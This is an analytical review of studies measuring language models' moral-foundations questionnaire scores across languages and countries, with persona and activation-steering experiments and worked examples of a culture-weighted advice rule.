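A model can answer a questionnaire carelessly and still get normal average scores. Andersen and Dichas gave six models the Norwegian version of MFQ-1, in which each foundation's score runs from 6 to 36, and compared them with 1,282 Norwegians who had answered it in 2021. They used the questionnaire's two control questions to check whether the models' answers depended on what the items were about. Three models failed, including both that had been specialized in Norwegian. One of the three gave much the same digit to most items. Yet the average scores of all three were close to the Norwegian averages, because the average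 person also scores near the middle. Judged only by their averages, these models would have been among the most human-like.

A deeper doubt is whether the scores are comparable. When Peereboom and colleagues gave personality tests to models, the items did not group as they do when people answer them. Andersen and Dichas could not check this for the moral items, because they asked each one in a separate conversation. A model's purity score may therefore be an average of six unrelated answers.

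### Whose answers the models resemble

Two 2023 projects began this line of research. Abdulhai and colleagues gave MFQ-1 in English to GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, compared the models' answers with those of mostly American respondents, and searched for prompts that would change the scores. *Which Humans?*, by Atari, Henrich and co-authors, found that GPT models answered the World Values Survey more like people from countries culturally close to the United States than like people from culturally distant ones. In 2025, Zewail, Graham, Atari and a colleague found that models also leaned Western on MFQ-2 and gave purity low ratings.

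All of these models came from American companies, so Haslett and colleagues tested ten Chinese models, including DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and two versions of Qwen, alongside ten American ones. They compared the models' answers with those of 517 Chinese and 515 American respondents. All 20 models answered MFQ-2 more like the American respondents, and this tendency was as strong in the Chinese models as in the American ones. On a similarity measure with a maximum of 1, the models were about .18 closer to the American respondents than to the Chinese respondents. On 19 World Values Survey questions about whether acts such as divorce or euthanasia can be justified, the gap was about .30, and only slightly smaller for the Chinese models.

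The Chinese sample accounts for some of the MFQ-2 gap. Even the average Chinese answers were slightly more similar to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people, which suggests that the Chinese answers followed a less regular pattern and that almost any profile would match them poorly. But all 20 models leaned towards the Americans more than the Chinese average did, so the sample doesn't explain the whole gap.

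Care contributed most to the gap. Americans and models rated the care statements higher than any others, while Chinese respondents gave them middling ratings. When the researchers removed the care items, the gap shrank by about a third. They suspect this comes from training models to be harmless, since moral foundations theory treats harm as the opposite of care. That is plausible, but care also had the highest average in several other countries, including Nigeria, so a comparison of two countries can't show whether a profile is distinctively American or very common.

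The newest models in this study date from mid-2025, and their makers have since released others. Models also differ from one another, and not all of them score low on purity. In the Norwegian study, Google's Gemma 4, a small model, scored 33.0 on care against the Norwegian average of 26.7, but was close to the Norwegians on loyalty, authority and purity. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B scored 26.7 on purity, against the Norwegian average of 20.0.

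### Changing the language

There is only weak evidence that a developer could get a model to express local values by letting people write in their own language, though a model that learned Arabic from Arabic texts might also have learned Arab moral views. When Haslett and colleagues gave the MFQ-2 in Chinese, the models' answers moved towards those of the Chinese respondents, but matching the language raised similarity by only .017, about a tenth of the gap.

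In 2025, Aksoy gave MFQ-2 to models in eight languages and found higher ratings for care, loyalty and purity in Western languages such as English and French than in Chinese and Japanese. The Japanese result fits Japan's low human averages, but the Chinese result fits the human data less well, because Haslett's Chinese respondents rated loyalty highly.

In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave models the older questionnaire in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish, with several wordings of the prompt. Care scores were high in most languages. Answers were lower on loyalty and authority in English and higher on purity in Hindi, while the Arabic and Spanish profiles were comparatively flat. These results are provisional, because the researchers state that the figure showing them, along with its description, comes from an earlier set of languages and that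 they still have to redo the Arabic and Russian results.

The flat Arabic profile, if it holds up, has two possible explanations. The models may have imitated Arabic speakers well, since Egyptians' own averages on MFQ-2 lie close together. Or they may have been worse at distinguishing the items in Arabic, as the careless models were in Norwegian. The same researchers' tests on moral dilemmas make the second explanation more likely. They scored how well the models matched the majority choice of people who had judged the dilemmas in each language, with 1 as a perfect match. The scores were .75 in English, .63 in Spanish, .62 in Chinese, .57 in Russian, .47 in Arabic and .32 in Hindi. Arabic and Hindi speakers therefore seem to get a less accurate picture of local opinion than English speakers do.

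### Asking a model to answer as someone else

The easiest way to shift a model's answers is to put a persona in the prompt, which is a description of a person and can be as short as "You are from China". In Haslett's study, a matching nationality raised similarity on MFQ-2 by only .014, even less than a matching language did.

Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, did the same for all 19 countries with MFQ-2 averages. He asked six open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families to answer as a person from each country, 50 times per country, and concluded that models flatten moral differences between cultures and represent Western countries better. His tables support this less clearly than he suggests. The country made no detectable difference to 34 of the 36 items for Mistral 7B, the smallest Mistral model, but it changed at least 32 items for three of the six models.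 Averaged over the models, the answers matched the human averages best for South Africa, and Ireland was among the four worst matches.

The size of the mismatches is also hard to interpret. Münker describes his measure as the mean absolute difference between human and model answers, which can't exceed 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, yet the table gives 4.79 for Mistral 7B answering as an Egyptian. The figures may still be good enough to rank countries, and the mismatch was by far the largest for Japan, averaging 2.97. Münker takes this as evidence that models represent East Asian morality badly, but response style probably explains much of Japan's low human averages. A model that had learned a lot about Japanese morality but nothing about how Japanese people fill in questionnaires would score just as badly.

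Personas that describe what someone believes have much larger effects. In *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) built personas from ten traits in the World Values Survey, such as religiosity, national pride, trust and views on gender equality. They had a model write a short biography for each of the 93,312 possible combinations of trait levels, then answer MFQ-2 as that person. The table gives average scores by how important religion was to the persona.

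| Importance of religion | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all important | 3.53 | 2.55 |
| Not very important | 3.59 | 2.69 |
| Quite important | 4.30 | 4.09 |

Authority rose a little further, to 4.42, for personas to whom religion was very important. Loyalty rose with national pride, from 2.77 for personas who were not at all proud of their country to 4.61 for those who were very proud. Care varied much less, averaging between 4.1 and 4.8 across the groups defined by the relevant traits. In most of these groups it was higher than the human average in Egypt (4.38), which was the highest of any country.

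The gap in purity scores between the most and least religious personas in the table is realistic. It is 1.54 points, about the same as the gap between Muslims and people with no religion in the human data. But the scores jump between personas who thought religion "not very" important and those who thought it "quite" important. Three quarters of the first group scored below 3.2 on purity and three quarters of the second scored above 3.8, so the two groups overlap far less than real believers and unbelievers do.

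Such a model reproduces stereotypes, getting the average difference between groups about right but leaving out most of the variation within them. It would give the wrong profile to a secular Egyptian who cares about chastity or a devout Catholic who doesn't. Greco and colleagues warn that their personas may reinforce stereotypes and cultural caricatures, and that some of the 93,312 combinations may hardly exist in real life. When they repeated the work with two other models, the binding foundations again varied more than care, but the traits that best predicted each foundation changed. Their model also generated a plausible country for each persona, mostly in North America and Europe, with the United States the most common.

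### The Norwegian persona

Andersen and Dichas used a persona to bring models closer to one country's averages. It describes an adult Norwegian, picked at random for a survey, who grew up in a Nordic welfare society and has a moderate moral outlook typical of Norwegians. It names none of the foundations. They measured the result with the squared Mahalanobis distance, which counts a gap for less if people differ widely on that foundation. For one foundation alone it would be:

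distance = ((model's score − average person's score) ÷ standard deviation among people)²

Norwegians' purity scores have a standard deviation of 5.0, so Qwen3-14B's purity score, which is 6.7 points too high, would by itself give a distance of about 1.8. With five foundations, the formula also accounts for correlations between them. Norwegians who score high on care usually score high on fairness, so a model that scores high on care and low on fairness is further away than one that scores high on both.

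The persona reduced the distance from 3.65 to 2.05 for Gemma 4 (44 percent), from 6.26 to 2.37 for Qwen3-14B (62 percent), and from 11.59 to 2.69 for the smaller Qwen3-8B (77 percent). It did not help the three models that had failed the attention check. According to Andersen and Dichas, the most striking part of the finding is that the models had never seen the survey's results.

The models may have used knowledge of Norway, but the prompt also specifies a moderate person who answers attentively. Moderate answers alone would bring an exaggerated profile like Gemma's closer to any population's average. A persona of a moderate Egyptian or American would have helped tell these explanations apart, but the researchers tried only Norwegian personas and two that described moral convictions. They also had no second Norwegian sample to test against.

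The order of the answer options mattered even more. When Andersen and Dichas reversed the scale, so that 1 meant strong agreement, Gemma's distance without a persona fell from 5.42 to 2.80 and Qwen3-14B's from 8.98 to 4.42. Each drop was larger than the persona's effect on the same model. They therefore averaged the two orders, which is sensible, though they admit they don't know which order gives the truer profile.

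The personas that described convictions shifted the answers more. One cares above all about protecting vulnerable people and treating everyone fairly, and the other about loyalty, institutions and tradition. Andersen and Dichas added the increase in care and fairness scores under the first persona to the increase in binding foundation scores under the second. The total was between 20 and 33 points out of a possible 60 for the three attentive models. A developer can therefore easily make a model sound traditional, but matching a particular population is much harder because it requires knowing how traditional its people are about each concern.

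### Shifting a model from the inside

Activation steering changes a model's internal calculations instead of its instructions. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces lists of numbers called activations. Researchers record the activations for text that expresses a moral concern, such as loyalty, and for contrasting text. They take the difference and add a multiple of it to the activations while the model answers. If the difference captures only loyalty, the model's answers should give more weight to loyalty and otherwise stay the same.

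Andersen and Dichas tried this with a single pair of sentences, one about loyalty and one about betrayal. The table shows the results for Gemma 4 with the answer options in their normal order.

| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity | Distance from Norwegians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian average | 26.7 | 27.0 | 21.6 | 22.0 | 20.0 | 0 |
| Gemma 4, unchanged | 34.7 | 34.7 | 24.2 | 22.1 | 24.7 | 5.42 |
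| Pushed towards loyalty | 27.0 | 26.9 | 29.9 | 30.4 | 30.6 | 5.67 |
| Pushed towards betrayal | 29.9 | 29.7 | 25.2 | 25.4 | 26.3 | 1.87 |

The push towards loyalty raised loyalty by 5.7 points, authority by more than 8 and purity by 5.9, and it lowered care and fairness by nearly 8 points each. The rises in authority and purity resemble a pattern in people, since Norwegians who score high on loyalty also tend to score high on those two. But the fall in care doesn't fit that pattern, because loyalty and care are positively correlated among Norwegians (.37).

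The push towards betrayal should have lowered the loyalty score but raised it by one point, and also lowered the scores for care and fairness. Both pushes seem mostly to have blurred the differences between items. In the two Qwen models, the loyalty push left all five foundations within 0.13 points of one another. The push towards betrayal brought Gemma much closer to the Norwegian average. A developer who tracked only the distance to that average would think Gemma had become more Norwegian, when it had mainly become less able to distinguish the foundations.

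The method may have failed because it was so simple. The two sentences in a single pair also differ in topic, tone and vocabulary, and Andersen and Dichas made the change at the same layer in every model. For *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) used many short scenarios for each foundation, so such accidental differences should partly cancel out, and chose the best layer for each model. They report predictable shifts in answers related to the chosen foundation in 14 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families.

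Yu and colleagues also found that the foundations correspond to clearly separable patterns inside the models, and they take this as evidence against Kurt Gray's harm theory. That conclusion seems too strong, because purity scenarios often involve sex or food and loyalty scenarios often involve teams or countries. A model could therefore separate them by subject without representing separate moral concerns.

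Matching a world majority's moral weights would require this steering to be very precise. A method that strengthens a model's endorsement of loyalty by weakening its endorsement of care would not match culturally distant countries, where people tend to endorse both a little more strongly.

### Whether the scores predict advice

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, tested whether a model's questionnaire scores are related to how it behaves. They gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality (MFQ-1 for the last) and ran each item five times. They then reworded the items, changed the punctuation at the end of the prompt and reversed the order of the answer options. Answers stayed fairly stable when the wording or punctuation changed, but much less so when the options were reversed, especially for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5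 7B. Reversing the options has little or no effect on people.

The researchers also asked the models for advice on realistic dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's poor work to a manager. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether the advice affirmed the foundation at stake. Advice not to oppose someone in authority, for example, counted as high on authority. If the questionnaire worked, models with high authority scores would give more of this advice. Jung and colleagues did not find this pattern for any of the three questionnaires. For sexism and racism, models with higher scores even showed less of the behaviour.

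MFQ-1 scores did not predict the models' advice, so nobody should present a model's authority score as a forecast of its advice. But the comparison can't rule out a moderate relationship, because with only 17 models a correlation has to reach about .48 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The result also doesn't show that models are more inconsistent than people, whose scores are poor predictors of conduct too, as in the Turkish money games.

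Other research points the same way. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compares models' questionnaire scores with the answers they are likely to generate to realistic questions, though it covers general values and personality traits rather than moral foundations. Farid and colleagues tested whether the MFQ-2 scores of the people who had judged their dilemmas predicted the models' choices. Care scores did not predict the choices in any of the six languages, and no foundation's scores did in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi.

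These doubts also apply to the methods of shifting a model. Andersen and Dichas did not test whether a Norwegian persona that brings questionnaire scores closer to the average also changes what the model tells a Norwegian who has quarrelled with her father. Grading the advice itself is more direct, but the grader is usually another language model, which may have the same leanings as the models it grades.

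## How an AI with majority weights would answer everyday questions

Since models' questionnaire scores are a poor guide to their advice, a developer might prefer to build the weights into the advice itself. The AI would score each possible course of action against the six concerns and recommend the one with the highest total:

value of an option = care weight × care score + equality weight × equality score + … + purity weight × purity score

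A score runs from −2, for an option that seriously violates a concern, to +2, for one that strongly serves it, and is 0 if the concern is irrelevant. This rule is only an illustration. Nobody has shown that people judge by adding up weighted concerns, and the scores in the examples below are guesses that another designer could set differently.

Only the ratios between the weights affect which option wins, so the weight on care can be set to 1. Dividing each country's other MFQ-2 averages by its care average gives a New Zealand-like and an Egypt-like profile. These profiles are the shares calculated earlier, rescaled.

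| Profile | Care | Equality | Proportionality | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand-like | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Egypt-like | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

The two profiles differ most on purity and hardly at all on authority.

### Four questions

An 84-year-old widow has fallen twice. She wants to go on living with her son, who is out at work all day. A care home would have someone there day and night (care +2), but moving her there overrides her wishes (authority −1). If she stays, she is alone for nine hours a day (care −1) but gets what she wants (authority +1). Under New Zealand-like weights, the care home scores 2 − 0.91 = 1.09 and staying scores −1 + 0.91 = −0.09. Under Egypt-like weights, the scores are 1.05 and −0.05. Staying would score higher only if authority weighed more than 1.5 times as much as care,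 and the highest ratio in any of the 19 countries is 1.05, in Peru.

If the designer decides that the son also owes his mother loyalty, and scores the care home −1 and staying +1 on loyalty, staying wins under both profiles, by 0.75 to 0.25 in New Zealand and 0.96 to 0.04 in Egypt. The answer therefore depends on whether the designer counts the son's duty under two headings, and not on which of the two countries' weights the AI uses. Counting the duty as loyalty is also doubtful, because the loyalty statements of Atari and colleagues leave out the family.

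The second question comes from a man who learns that his brother has been stealing from the shop where he works. We can treat care as equal for both options, since the brother may go to prison and the shopkeeper is losing money she needs. Reporting him to the police serves proportionality (+2), which in MFQ-2 includes feeling good when cheaters get caught and punished, and violates loyalty (−2). Keeping quiet does the reverse. Under New Zealand-like weights, reporting scores 0.20 and keeping quiet scores −0.20. Under Egypt-like weights, keeping quiet scores 0.02 and reporting scores −0.02, which is effectively a tie. The two options tie exactly when loyalty and proportionality have equal weight, and keeping quiet wins when loyalty has more. Loyalty has the higher average in only four of the 19 countries (Egypt, Kenya, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates), and in Egypt the difference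 is 0.05 points, while each average is uncertain by about 0.1.

A third option is to make the brother pay the money back. If this earns one point each for proportionality and loyalty, it scores 1.78 in New Zealand and 2.01 in Egypt, far more than either of the other options. An AI that thought of it would suggest it first in both countries.

If a couple asks whether to live together before marriage, the answer depends on the moral weights. Moving in lets them find out whether they get on, and they want to be together (care +2), but it violates the usual purity rule (−2). Waiting is somewhat worse for them (care −1) but keeps the rule (purity +2). Moving in wins 0.66 to 0.34 under New Zealand-like weights, while waiting wins 0.92 to 0.08 under Egypt-like weights. Waiting wins when purity weighs more than three quarters as much as care.

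Only care can count in the couple's favor here, because none of the six concerns covers the freedom to run one's own life. Many New Zealanders would probably say that this is the couple's own business, but the rule has no way to include that. If the couple's parents object, and the designer scores this as authority −1 for moving in and +1 for waiting, then waiting wins in New Zealand as well, by 1.25 to −0.25.

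Finally, a junior employee notices in a meeting that a senior colleague has put the wrong date on a slide. Correcting her in front of everyone spares the others some confusion (care +1) but is disrespectful (authority −2). Telling her privately afterwards is respectful (authority +1) but helps nobody in the room (care 0). Telling her privately scores clearly higher under both profiles, and correcting her publicly would score higher only if the authority weight were below 0.33.

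Raising the stakes changes the answer, although changing the country did not. If a nurse hears a senior doctor read out the wrong dose, speaking up at once scores +2 on care, and waiting scores −1 because it may hurt the patient. Speaking up at once wins under both profiles, but the verdict flips where authority weighs as much as care. Authority weighs slightly more than care in Mexico and Peru, so a nurse there would be advised to wait. Surely few people in Mexico believe the nurse should wait, but Mexican respondents to MFQ-2 never had to choose between a patient's safety and a doctor's dignity.

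| Options compared | New Zealand-like | Egypt-like | Verdict flips when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care home or staying with the son | 1.09 / −0.09 | 1.05 / −0.05 | authority weighs 1.5 |
| Reporting the brother or keeping quiet | 0.20 / −0.20 | −0.02 / 0.02 | loyalty equals proportionality |
| Moving in or waiting | 0.66 / 0.34 | 0.08 / 0.92 | purity weighs 0.75 |
| Correcting a slide in public or in private | −0.82 / 0.91 | −0.90 / 0.95 | authority weighs 0.33 |

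An AI with one set of weights for the whole world would have to give everyone the same answer to the third question. Averaged over the 19 countries, purity weighs 0.81 as much as care, or about 0.83 if countries are weighted by population. Both figures are above the flip point, so the AI would advise New Zealanders to wait too.

Where the verdict is the same in both countries, the weights change little else in the answer. The reasons for the care home have the same order and almost the same force. A designer who wants the answers to differ in tone could use how strongly people endorse each foundation instead of its relative weight. Egyptians rate authority at 4.18 and New Zealanders at 3.48, so the AI might make the same recommendation in both countries but say more in Egypt about the mother's wishes and suggest that her own brother raise the subject. For the theft, the order of reasons changes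 slightly. The New Zealand answer would start with what the shopkeeper is owed, and the Egyptian answer could start with either the shopkeeper or the brother.

### What people say when surveys ask directly

The predictions about the widow fit the survey data poorly. The World Values Survey (2023) asked 1,200 Egyptians face to face, in the summer of 2018, whether children have a duty to take care of an ill parent. Of these, 978 agreed strongly, 196 agreed and five disagreed. The question didn't mention care homes, and a son who pays for a good one could say that he has done his duty. People may also exaggerate their sense of duty in front of an interviewer. Still, most Egyptians would probably be surprised if an AI recommended the care home.

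Many people outside countries like Egypt also believe that adult children have a duty to care for aging parents. *Children’s sense of what they owe aging parents varies across Europe* summarizes an article based on a Twitter user's map of survey data, in which 93 percent of Georgians, 84 percent of Russians, 77 percent of Turks and 73 percent of the French agreed that adult children must provide long-term care for their parents. In New Zealand, family care customs vary between ethnic groups, according to STRiDE's *What are the social norms and traditions of family care?* (2022), which comes from a research project on dementia.

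The most useful survey answers about couples living together are missing. The standard World Values Survey questionnaire asks whether people would object to an unmarried couple as neighbours and whether sex before marriage can be justified. The variable list for Egypt (World Values Survey, 2023) includes neither question, presumably because they were too sensitive. A newer round began in January 2024 and should run until 2026, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey*. The Greek research organization diaNEOsis has published results for Greece, but the comparison between countries is still to come.

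Pew Research Center's *Americans especially likely to view fellow citizens as morally bad* (2026) has the newest results on specific acts. Between January and May 2025, Pew, an American polling organization, asked more than 30,000 adults in 25 countries whether nine acts were morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue. The survey left out Egypt and New Zealand and did not ask about living together. But seven of its countries also have MFQ-2 scores, so one can check whether higher purity weights go with more disapproval of related acts. The last three columns give the percentage who called each act unacceptable.

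| Country | Purity weight (care = 1) | Advice to the couple | Homosexuality | Divorce | Contraceptives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 0.68 | Move in | 19 | 12 | 4 |
| Mexico | 0.75 (just below the flip) | Move in | 24 | 24 | 11 |
| France | 0.76 | Wait | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| South Africa | 0.81 | Wait | 49 | 38 | 27 |
| Kenya | 0.85 | Wait | 80 | 30 | 28 |
| Japan | 0.87 | Wait | 21 | 7 | 6 |
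| Nigeria | 0.88 | Wait | 96 | 55 | 47 |

The AI would advise an Argentine couple to move in together and a French couple to wait, even though the French disapproved of all nine acts less than the Argentines did. Japan looks more puritanical than Kenya, although four times as many Kenyans condemn homosexuality. Japan's weight is high because its six averages are so close together, probably because of how Japanese respondents use the rating scale.

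Across these seven countries, the plain purity averages, not divided by care, correlate more strongly with disapproval of homosexuality (.90) than the relative weights do (.67). Their correlations with disapproval of abortion (.66) and of affairs (.46) are weaker. Seven countries are very few, but the figures suggest that a developer could learn roughly how a country feels about homosexuality from its purity score, and not much about its other rules.

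Experiments on reporting wrongdoers are relevant to the brother's theft. The psychologists Adam Waytz, James Dungan and Liane Young found in 2013 that people who valued fairness over loyalty were more willing to report unethical behaviour, and that drawing people's attention to fairness instead of loyalty had the same effect. This supports the basic idea of the scoring rule. But in experiments that Aaron Weidman, Ethan Kross and colleagues published in 2020, people expected to protect someone close to them who had done wrong, particularly after a serious theft. The rule would predict the opposite, since a bigger theft violates proportionality more. People's moral foundations made little difference to this tendency, and many said they would discipline the person themselves, much like the option of making the brother pay the money back. Both teams worked at American universities, so the results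 don't show what Egyptians would do.

### What language models do with everyday dilemmas

The rule implies that a change of culture should alter the reasons in an answer more easily than the verdict, but Farid and colleagues found nearly the reverse. They asked 13 open models in six languages whether actions in moral dilemmas were permissible, and had them explain their reasoning. The verdicts changed a good deal with the language. In the explanations from the best model, Qwen3.5-27B, the most common ethical framework in Arabic, Chinese, English, Russian and Spanish was utilitarian reasoning, which judges an act by how much good or harm it does overall. It accounted for 38 to 56 percent of the frameworks in those languages. In Hindi, the most common was duty, at 38 percent. Appeals to God's commands made up at most 3 percent in any language.

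If this holds for advice, an Egyptian who asks in Arabic about living with her fiancé might get a different verdict than a New Zealander would, with reasons about compatibility and rent that would not persuade her or her parents. The study is limited because another language model labelled the explanations, and a human expert checked only 40 of them, half in English and half in Hindi. Judging whether an act is permissible is also a narrower task than advising someone, which includes thinking of a third option.

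Farid and colleagues also tested whether the moral vocabulary in a dilemma predicted the verdict. In English, Russian and Chinese, models were more likely to call an act permissible when the dilemma used words about care and fairness, and less likely when it used words about loyalty, authority and purity. In Arabic, words about authority made permission more likely, and in Hindi, words about loyalty made it much more likely. It isn't clear that either direction of the loyalty effect means the model values loyalty more. A story full of words like "betray" and "traitor" also scores high on loyalty, and a model that condemns the act in that story is defending loyalty.

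Jung and colleagues tested ordinary advice but did not compare cultures. These studies do not yet show whether a model with Egypt-like scores would advise the widow's son differently.

### Whose elders, which nation, which purity rules

A weight on authority does not specify which authority counts, and that choice decides the case of the man whose brother steals. He may think of the police, or of his father, who has told him to keep the matter in the family. MFQ-2's statement about respect for authority could easily cover the police, but MFQ-2 also has a statement about obedience to parents. Reporting wins under both profiles if the designer scores the police (+1 for reporting, −1 for silence), and silence wins under both if she scores the father instead.

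Loyalty has the same gap. One MFQ-2 statement is that everyone should defend their country if called upon. A man whose two countries of citizenship are at war can agree with it completely and still not know which army to join. Another is that everyone should love their own community, which is hard for a woman to apply when her village and her church disagree about her.

Purity has the widest gap, because its rules differ so much between populations that care about it equally. According to Pew, 59 percent of Swedes call using marijuana unacceptable and 5 percent call homosexuality unacceptable. Among Americans, 23 percent call using marijuana unacceptable and 39 percent call homosexuality unacceptable. No single purity weight can produce both patterns. If the two acts had the same purity score, a weight high enough to condemn marijuana in Sweden would also condemn homosexuality there. In Italy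 71 percent object to gambling, compared with 32 percent in France, although the same share object to homosexuality in both countries. A Hindu and a Muslim with identical purity scores may avoid different meats.

The designer therefore needs a list of local rules as well as the weights, and the best source for that list is a survey about the acts themselves. But a designer who already knows that 80 percent of Turks call homosexuality unacceptable gains little from a purity weight. The weights would be most useful for questions that no survey has covered, where the list of local rules is probably missing too. The weights might still help when a known rule conflicts with another concern, such as when a fast would endanger a sick person, provided someone has measured that trade-off directly.

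### People whom the majority condemns

A gay man who asks whether to move in with his partner would get the worst result from the rule. If the designer gives his case the same scores as the unmarried couple's, Egypt-like weights recommend waiting, even though he has no wedding to wait for. In Pew's survey, 96 percent of Nigerians, 93 percent of Indonesians and 80 percent of Kenyans call homosexuality unacceptable. Whether this amounts to a world majority depends on how one counts. A majority says so in only six of the 25 countries, but weighted by rough population figures, about half of adults across all 25 do, mostly because of India (59 percent). The survey does not cover China.

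Someone who leaves a religion would fare no better. If a young woman has stopped believing and asks whether she should tell her parents, loyalty, authority and purity can all count against her. Only care counts in her favor, and some of it favors her parents. People like her are also hard to find in the data. Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) lists 1,010 Muslims among its 1,048 Turkish respondents and gives no separate figures for the other 38.

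Supporters of majority weights can reply that calling an act wrong is different from wanting to hurt the person who does it. Pew asked only whether acts were acceptable. Haidt's interviewers in Brazil and Philadelphia asked separately whether an act was wrong everywhere and whether someone should stop it, and the answers often differed. Supporters can also argue that the widely shared concern for care might protect people whom the majority condemns. These replies have some merit, but they help less with advice than with punishment. An AI that tells a man to leave the person he loves harms him if he listens, however kindly it says so.

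The better reply is to set a floor, where the developer could decide that loyalty, authority and purity never justify advice that would seriously harm someone, and use the majority's weights only for what remains. This would deal with most of the bad cases. The floor can't come from the majority's weights, however, because in Egypt they put purity almost level with care. It needs another basis, such as human rights, and adopting it means accepting that the majority does not settle everything. People will also disagree about what counts as harm. If Kurt Gray is right that believers see sin as an injury to the soul or to God, some of them will object that the floor doesn't protect against that injury.

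### Someone who disagrees with their neighbours

Few people who ask for advice hold the average view of their country. In South Korea, 56 percent call homosexuality unacceptable, but the share is 71 percent among Christians and 45 percent among people with no religion. In Greece, 40 percent of men and 20 percent of women say so. The gap is wider between parties in the United States, at 59 percent of Republicans and 20 percent of Democrats, according to Pew Research Center (2026). Views also differ by education. In Mexico, 70 percent of adults without a secondary education call using marijuana wrong, compared with 39 percent of other adults.

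A majority can also disappear in a little over a decade. In 2013, 59 percent of Kenyans told Pew that divorce was morally unacceptable, and in 2025 only 30 percent did. An AI with weights from 2013 would still be advising Kenyan wives based on a view most Kenyans no longer hold. In India the figure rose from 53 to 65 percent, mostly because women's views changed.

People could tell the AI what they believe, and it could then use their weights, with the majority's weights as a default for people who say nothing. This works for the couple who want to live together, because the decision is mostly theirs. It works less well for the theft, because the shopkeeper also has an interest and using the brother's weights would suit the brother. A default also has more influence than it seems to, since most people who ask a short question won't state their moral outlook. Often the AI could just ask a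 one-line question. "Would your parents mind, and does that matter to you?" would tell it more about the couple's situation than any national average.

### Describing a norm and endorsing it

Many of these objections are weaker if the AI reports what people think and leaves the judgment to the asker. Someone can check the claim "Most people in Indonesia would disapprove," whereas "You should wait" is advice that carries whatever authority the asker gives the AI. The young woman who no longer believes may badly need a report of what people think, because her relatives' likely reaction affects her safety. She can use that information without agreeing with them.

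Models already behave somewhat differently when they answer as themselves and when they are given an identity. When Haslett and colleagues asked 20 models to rate how justifiable various acts were, five refused every time to answer some of the questions, such as the one on abortion. When the prompt gave the models a Chinese or American identity, more of them answered. A developer might prefer this, since a model that speaks as a Chinese citizen commits nobody to the view. But the researchers also found that the Chinese identity barely moved the answers towards those of Chinese people. A model speaking as a Chinese citizen may well be giving its usual answer under another name, and the user has no way to tell.

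A good description of a country's views on an act needs figures on that act, which moral weights do not supply, and it has to include the people who don't consider the act a moral issue. In Mexico, 60 percent call abortion unacceptable, 15 percent call it acceptable and 20 percent say it isn't a moral issue. "Most Mexicans think it is wrong" is accurate, but it leaves out that last group. In Australia, 43 percent say homosexuality is acceptable and another 43 percent say it is not a moral issue. Under the scoring rule, people in the second group would give purity a score of 0 on homosexuality, and a national average of purity scores cannot show that.

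Describing a norm is also not enough when the asker already knows it. The widow's son in Cairo knows that nearly everyone around him thinks children should look after their parents. He probably agrees, and he is asking because his mother has fallen twice and he has to be at work at eight.
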